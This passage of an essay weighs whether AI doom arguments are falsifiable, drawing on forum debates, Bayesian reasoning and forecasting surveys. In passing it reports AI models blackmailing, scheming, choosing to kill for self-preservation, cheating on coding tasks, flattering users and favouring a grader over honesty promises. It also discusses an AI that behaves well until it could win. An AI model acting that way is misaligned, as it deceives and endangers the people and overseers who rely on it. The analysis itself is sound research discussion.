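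A defender of MIRI gave the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed centuries before the aeroplane that people would be able to fly because birds could. He was right, although his early designs had little in common with the machines that eventually flew. Similarly, the human brain is proof that matter can be intelligent, which is the first step of the risk argument. But birds were evidence only that flight was possible, and gave Leonardo no way to tell whether the first passengers would survive. Barnett had already accepted that superintelligence is possible.

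### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Kokotajlo's main reply was that people who call a theory unfalsifiable ignore the rival theory it should be compared with. After discussing the matter with Barnett in person, he wrote that a theory can only be unfalsifiable relative to a rival that makes the same predictions, and the rival is then just as unfalsifiable. If MIRI's theory and an optimistic theory make the same predictions until it is too late to act, neither side can claim that the evidence favours it. The optimist may still have a lower starting credence in doom, but needs some other argument for it.

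Another comment illustrated the point with a cartoon of a dog in a burning room. The pessimists predict that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter, and the dog will die. The first two predictions are a good test against people who think the fire will go out, but not against someone who agrees that it will grow and thinks the dog will somehow survive.

One commenter objected that falsifiability is not symmetric, and compared "Jesus will come again" with "Jesus will not come again". His coming would refute the second claim, but no number of days without it would refute the first. Popper illustrated the same asymmetry with ravens. The commenter also described a theory that the sky may or may not be green. No observation could refute that theory, whereas "the sky is green" can be refuted, and Kokotajlo's definition hides this difference.

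Kokotajlo answered that someone who expects the Second Coming must give some probability to its happening tomorrow, so each day without it is slight evidence against the belief. Suppose someone starts with 50% credence in the belief and thinks that, if it is true, the event has a 1% chance of happening each year. After a century without the event, their credence should have fallen to about 27%. This calculation requires a stated rate, so a believer who will say only that the event will happen "eventually" never has to lower their credence.

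The disagreement is partly about what "falsifiable" means. Popper's meaning concerns what a theory rules out, and Kokotajlo's concerns whether evidence can separate one theory from another. Kokotajlo's is more useful for choosing between pessimists and optimists, because the choice depends on whether they expect different things. But his symmetry holds only when both give the same probability to each possible observation. Suppose an optimist is 95% confident that the next AI system will behave well, and a pessimist says that anything could happen, which comes to perhaps 50%. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, so each system that behaves well nearly halves the odds on the pessimist's theory.

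Some pessimists do make a prediction that could fail. In one discussion, a commenter who expected disaster said that AI would look great until it exploded, and agreed that being alive in twenty or thirty years would count against this view. That prediction meets Popper's standard of falsifiability, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do before then. Good years in the meantime wouldn't support either side, because optimists expect them too.

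Kokotajlo also thought the pessimists deserved credit for earlier predictions. They had said human-level AI was coming and would be dangerous, while most people said it was not coming. Now that many of those people accept that it is coming, he found it frustrating to hear them call the warning of danger unfalsifiable. In MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, a commenter found the claims that an AI could make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. No failure could have refuted these claims, which have the same form as "there are white ravens", but the commenter thought they had aged very well. That is to the credit of people who took powerful AI seriously when few others did, but it does not favour the pessimists over optimists who also expected powerful AI.

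### Evidence has to be able to count both ways

The rule that best separates fair uses of evidence from unfair ones comes from Yudkowsky himself. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) retells the priest Friedrich Spee's 1631 account of how courts condemned witches. The courts took a bad life as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as further proof.

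Conservation of expected evidence rules this out. Let H be a hypothesis and E an observation that may or may not occur:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

A person's credence before seeing the result must equal the average of the credences they would have after each possible result, weighted by each result's probability. If one result would raise the credence, another must lower it. This follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so it applies to anyone who uses credences.

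Suppose someone has a credence of 0.30 in a theory that advanced AI will end in doom. Before researchers test whether current models behave well, this person puts the chance of good behaviour at 0.80 if the theory is true and 0.95 if it is false. The overall chance of good behaviour is then 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.905.

| Result | Chance of the result | Likelihood ratio | New credence in doom |
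|---|---|---|---|
| Current models behave well | 0.905 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Current models behave badly | 0.095 | 4 | 0.63 |

The average is 0.905 × 0.265 + 0.095 × 0.632, which is 0.30 again.

A pessimist can therefore consistently give little weight to good behaviour and a lot to bad behaviour. Good behaviour was likely either way, so it moves the pessimist's credence by less than four percentage points, while bad behaviour moves it by thirty-three. These shifts balance when weighted by their probabilities, because the pessimist thought bad behaviour unlikely. Someone who had expected bad behaviour could not consistently change their credence so much on seeing it.

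A pessimist can't consistently ignore good behaviour and still count bad behaviour as confirmation. Suppose a dangerous AI would hide its aims so well that the chance of good behaviour is 0.95 whether or not the theory is true. The credence then stays at 0.30 whether the AI behaves well or badly. This answers the old complaint that a disobedient AI confirms the theory while an obedient one never counts against it. People who reason that way make the same mistake as the witch-hunters, but the theory doesn't require them to.

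Small updates can also add up. Ten independent tests with good results would lower the credence from 0.30 to about 0.07. Tests on ten similar models are not independent, though. If all ten models share a hidden flaw that only appears in more capable systems, the last nine tests add very little evidence beyond the first.

One commenter applied the rule to MIRI. If its researchers had grown more confident because of what they had observed, other observations could have made them less confident, so their theory was testable all along. Somebody replied that a mathematician can come to know a theorem overnight without observing anything. That is a fair answer, but it means that the confidence came from an argument, which other people have to be able to check. Another commenter did cite observations for becoming more pessimistic, saying that other researchers kept offering plans with visible flaws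 and that their consensus views rested on weak reasoning. The commenter therefore predicted that the field would still have no clear theory of alignment, meaning how to give an AI the aims its developers intend. That prediction can fail, but an optimist who thinks current methods can work without such a theory might make it too.

### Do current AIs tell us anything about superintelligence?

The calculation assumed that the behaviour of current models is evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, argued that it provides almost no such evidence. According to Ruthenis, the fear was always about systems that model the world and plot to change it as humans do, but with more ability and different values, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are not of that kind.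 On this view, evidence that they don't plot in secret shows that they lack human-like general intelligence, but is little guide to what a system that had it would do. Ruthenis compared studying current models for this purpose to studying gorillas' brains to learn how to win an argument about moral philosophy.

Doubt about whether current models are relevant to superintelligence weakens the evidence in both directions. Suppose the person in the example thinks there is a one in ten chance that current models resemble superintelligence in the ways that matter. If they don't resemble it, the person expects them to behave well 95% of the time whether or not the theory is true. Good behaviour then lowers the credence from 0.30 to 0.297, and bad behaviour raises it to 0.36, compared with 0.63 without the doubt. A pessimist who dismisses well-behaved chatbots on these grounds has to discount badly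 behaved ones as well.

Critics of the post questioned its comparison with humans. Ruthenis had pointed to human conquest and to bitter conflicts between groups with nearly identical values. One critic replied that humans also tend to care about each other and have not destroyed the world, so the same comparison could support the opposite conclusion. An analogy is useful only if the same causes operate in both cases, and nobody had shown that future AI would acquire its aims as humans do. The objection also applies to anyone who expects superintelligence to behave like today's chatbots.

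Another critic agreed that well-behaved chatbots are not much evidence about more powerful systems, but thought "nearly no data" went too far. Researchers can also deliberately train a model to have a hidden flaw, then study how the flaw arises and whether they can remove it. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, and agreed that current systems give some information about how training shapes a model. This is a large concession because the second step of the risk argument is about how training shapes a model.

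In a parallel dispute, critics said the older arguments had implied that it would be very hard to get a system like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to do what people meant instead of what they literally said. But a fairly simple method worked well, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand people, and had doubted only that it would share their aims. Both sides already knew the result when they argued about what the theory had implied. Predictions written down beforehand are more useful because they avoid this problem. One critic therefore asked a defender to say when the method would stop working. The defender expected that to happen with systems that pursue goals independently, understand their own situation well, and reason in ways that people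 can't inspect. The defender gave no date, but researchers can look for those three properties.

Ruthenis made the bolder prediction that even language models a thousand times larger would neither end the world nor produce great scientific discoveries, because the same missing ability made them safe and limited them. In the comments, Ruthenis described a result that would count against this. While writing software, an AI would run into an unsolved mathematical problem, notice it, and work out the new theory it needed, with several layers of new concepts. AIs would have to do this routinely and in most fields, while being similar to the language models of the time and as safe.

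This is the kind of prediction Barnett had asked for, since many optimists expected language models to become very capable and stay safe. But if a language model made great discoveries and then turned dangerous, Ruthenis could defend the prediction by saying that its developers had changed it so much that it was no longer the same kind of system. Ruthenis even warned in the post that a small change to the design might remove the safety without anybody noticing. The prediction is testable only if people agree in advance on which changes would make a model a different kind of system.

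## 2025–2026: Evidence from present AI systems and from forecasters

Yudkowsky and Soares did point to existing models in support of their 2025 book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues mostly from theory and parables, but its online supplement lists six kinds of misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", meaning aims that only mostly coincide with being helpful:

- Claude Opus 4, a model made by the company Anthropic, blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages during testing.
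- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic had constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

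In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published that November, Barnett and colleagues treat the same list as evidence against the book. They founded Mechanize, a start-up, to automate work with AI, and they would probably lose their business if governments took the book's advice. This conflict of interest is a reason to check their facts, but it doesn't make their arguments wrong.

### Alien drives or human ones?

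Barnett and colleagues argued that everything on the list is distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They concluded that a theory of "human drives" fits the six cases better, and added that such behaviour is rare.

Both theories predict human-looking misbehaviour. Developers first train language models to imitate human writing, which is full of flattery and blackmail, so a model would probably misbehave in human ways whatever its underlying aims were. The likelihood ratio between the two theories is therefore close to 1. However, the list is evidence against the view, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the AI companies, that making AIs nice is easy.

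S.K., who answered the essay line by line on LessWrong, proposed a better example of an alien drive. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about them on Reddit, and two Claude models showed the same obsession. No developer had intended this, and few people behave that way. But people have written plenty of mystical prose about spirals, so someone who argues that AI drives are human-like could cite this case too. Because nobody defined "alien" beforehand, each side can count almost any new case as support.

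A better test, suggested by S.K.'s remarks on Grok, would be to give models and people the same small changes in instructions and compare how they respond. If models' drives are human, models and people should change their behavior in similar ways. Grok had reportedly been told not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and S.K. thought that almost no ordinary person would respond to that instruction by playing MechaHitler.

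It isn't clear how much it matters whether AIs have alien preferences. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay by Barnett and colleagues was also posted, called alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human would also endanger everyone with different preferences. Barnett and colleagues had pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, and argued that anyone who accepts superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to them. But this requires the AIs to share human decency, and a list of human vices is not evidence that they do.

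### Is the theory unfalsifiable or refuted?

The essay calls a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about the systems that would precede a hostile superintelligence. It does not require the superintelligence itself as proof. This standard is reasonable, and close to the one Barnett set for MIRI in 2024.

But Barnett and colleagues also wrote that the theory most naturally predicts that people would catch today's models plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. The absence of such plots is evidence against the theory only if the theory does predict them, in which case it is falsifiable and has done badly. Barnett and colleagues argued that Yudkowsky and Soares always find their theories compatible with new evidence, either because they reinterpret the theories or because the theories were vague from the start. S.K. denied that the theory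 predicts plots by present models, since these models could not survive without people and so would gain nothing from killing everyone. That defence is plausible, but without this prediction the theory needs others to be falsifiable.

S.K. supplied one by suggesting that training gives models aims that are easy to learn and merely correlate with the intended goal, such as flattering users because flattery earns approval. Researchers can look for such aims now, but finding them would do little to vindicate Yudkowsky in particular. Another commenter on the essay cited a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Specialists therefore knew before MIRI existed that AI systems exploit badly designed rewards, and many of them never expected a catastrophe.

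The two sides also disagree about whether to expect training to produce unintended aims. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but gave them a liking for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues replied that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every connection in the network, they said. They thought training was more like a child's upbringing and argued that "you do get what you train for", since someone raised where everybody condemns lending at interest will reliably condemn it too.

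One critic answered that training does adjust every connection in the network, but only by applying a simple rule to a simple score. Developers don't know which changes would give the network a particular aim, so access to every connection gives them less control than it seems. S.K. added that people raised to condemn extramarital sex have it anyway. Both analogies leave the matter open, but the claim that developers get what they train for is testable.

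### The attempt that matters

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only on AI systems too weak to kill everyone, and that those ideas must then work the first time on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line between the two kinds of system. They expect AIs to pass through a middle stage in which, like Microsoft, they are too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world. In that stage, they argue, people can notice problems and fix them. They cite OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became far more controllable as the company released them, found problems and fixed them.

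The usual reply is that success on weak models does not test what will happen with the first system that would win if it tried to rebel. There will be such a system however gradual the progress. Suppose a model would rebel only when it was certain that nobody was testing it and that it would succeed. It would pass every earlier test, and its developers might use it to help train its successors.

Gradual progress still helps, because it gives researchers more chances to find flaws and to test their explanations of why models behave as they do. But it cannot remove the final step from AI systems that would lose a conflict with humans to one that would win. Engineers take comparable steps when a theory has already made correct predictions across the range they can test, so optimists need a theory of how AI acquires aims as much as pessimists do. No test of behaviour could refute in advance the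 hypothesis that an AI will behave well until it can win. To test that, researchers would have to be able to read the AI's aims from its internal workings.

One effective altruist who reviewed the essay in 2026 agreed that pessimists should make testable predictions about earlier systems, and judged current models fairly well aligned, but thought the pessimists' theory might still be right. Barnett and Erdil had found it suspicious that people reach the same conclusion by so many different arguments. The reviewer found this normal in a young field, and noted that sceptics don't agree on their reasons either. The reviewer also thought that people's estimates of the danger mostly reflect the beliefs they started with.

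### Experiments that could have come out otherwise

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised much of the evidence for scheming AI, comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had trained a chimpanzee named Nim to sign, but concluded from videotapes that Nim had largely been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argued that researchers in both fields relied on anecdotes, read human traits into other agents, and lacked a strong theory to test. The criticism applies to most of the six cases, whether one calls the drives alien or human, because a striking transcript doesn't show what the model would have done in a comparable situation without the supposed motive.

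Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. They asked whether a model pursues what its developers want or what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. As long as the two agree, a model pursuing either one behaves identically, which is the difficulty behind the second step of the risk argument.

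The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training because a model might disbelieve claims placed in the prompt or recognise a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model followed its developers' wishes, the first copy should have kept the promise more often.

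The opposite happened when the researchers ran the test on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries things and the developers' software rewards the successes. Each result came from about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
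|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use. Disputes that did not involve the grader changed their behaviour comparatively little. The researchers also examined an open model trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

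This result supports a narrow form of the risk argument's second step. A different result could have refuted the claim that reinforcement learning makes models give more weight to the grader. Barnett and colleagues can say that OpenAI got what it trained for, since training rewarded whatever the grader scored highly, but then "what you train for" no longer means what the developers intended. The o3 versions had not had safety training, so the figures do not describe a finished product. They are also weak evidence about whether a superintelligence that sought reward would kill anyone.

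Højmark and colleagues also predicted that further reinforcement learning would make models rely more on pleasing the grader, because doing so scores well on many kinds of task. Researchers can check this by running the same test on later models with more of this training. If those models side with the grader no more often than the o3 versions did, the prediction fails, and pessimists who rely on it will need another mechanism.

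### Can a language model have a new idea?

Critics of the risk argument make predictions too. The writer whom Deutsch talked out of a decade of worry about AI holds that language models only remix their training data and do not originate explanations. On this view, making them larger will never produce a mind, because creating one requires a philosophical breakthrough in understanding creativity.

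In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July somebody using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that if a certain determinant of a polynomial map's derivatives is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map will undo the first. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

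Neither result was in the training data, because nobody had found it before. If "remix" means that a model can produce only what people have already discovered, these results refute the claim. A follower of Deutsch can still make the narrower claim that a counterexample disproves a conjecture without explaining anything, or that humans chose the problems. But Popper thought knowledge grows when people propose bold conjectures and refute them, so finding a refutation that mathematicians had missed for decades is a significant part of the process. Anyone who says that models can't create explanations should state what they would accept as one. Otherwise they can dismiss every new discovery as a remix, which makes their claim as hard to refute as the one they criticize.

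The same writer said that forecasting the growth of knowledge is impossible in principle, then predicted that AI will remain a tool, cause no long-term unemployment, and not become creative without a breakthrough. The first two predictions depend on inventions nobody has made yet, so by Deutsch's standard they look like prophecy. The writer also argued that a mind that surpassed humans intellectually should surpass them morally. The o3 results do not support this, since the later versions broke their promise more readily when they believed doing so would be rewarded. A defender could answer that the claim is only about persons and that o3 is not a person in Deutsch's sense.

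### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out whether people who disagree about AI also disagree about anything that will happen soon. In 2022 it ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them specialists in AI or other threats and others "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 88 superforecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while 29 AI experts gave a median of 3%. Extinction here included any fall in the human population below 5,000.

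The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for being right, so for distant dates they rewarded them for predicting one another's answers. The 20% of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' answers put the risk at only 0.088%. Their accuracy about their peers may show good judgement, or only familiarity with how other superforecasters think.

The sample had other weaknesses. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. This supports Chugg and Masrani's refusal to give a p(doom), at least for people who haven't thought much about the subject.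 Nobody had tested whether the wording affects experts as strongly.

Four months of discussion hardly changed any participant's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggested that people look for confirmation more freely as the risk of embarrassing feedback falls. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, so near-term events had little chance of proving them right or wrong.

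### Looking for evidence that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried experts for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

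The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

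That is a likelihood ratio of about 10, so the sceptics did think evidence could change their estimate of the danger. Near-term evidence could raise it a lot, but they thought the finding so unlikely that its absence would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%.

The groups agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of an outcome such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the worried group expected that around 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this around 2450. Much of their dispute was therefore about timing, and the sceptics' forecast for 2450 can't be refuted for a long time.

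### Do good forecasters know more about extinction?

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks. Neither sceptics nor pessimists can therefore cite their record on these questions as proof that they are right about extinction.

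Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. This favours the experts' view of how fast AI would improve by a likelihood ratio of nearly 4, but it is little evidence about whether capable AI would be dangerous. On the 38 questions overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that recent trends would continue. Masrani was right that trends end, but over two or three years, assuming they will continue can be more accurate than expert judgement, especially when many of the questions concern things that change slowly.

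Superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from 264 people nine months apart. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10, the superforecasters' average rating for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

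*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, which asked about disasters smaller than extinction. The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. The median expert also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance. People will be able to check the forecasts for 2050 much sooner than those for 2100.
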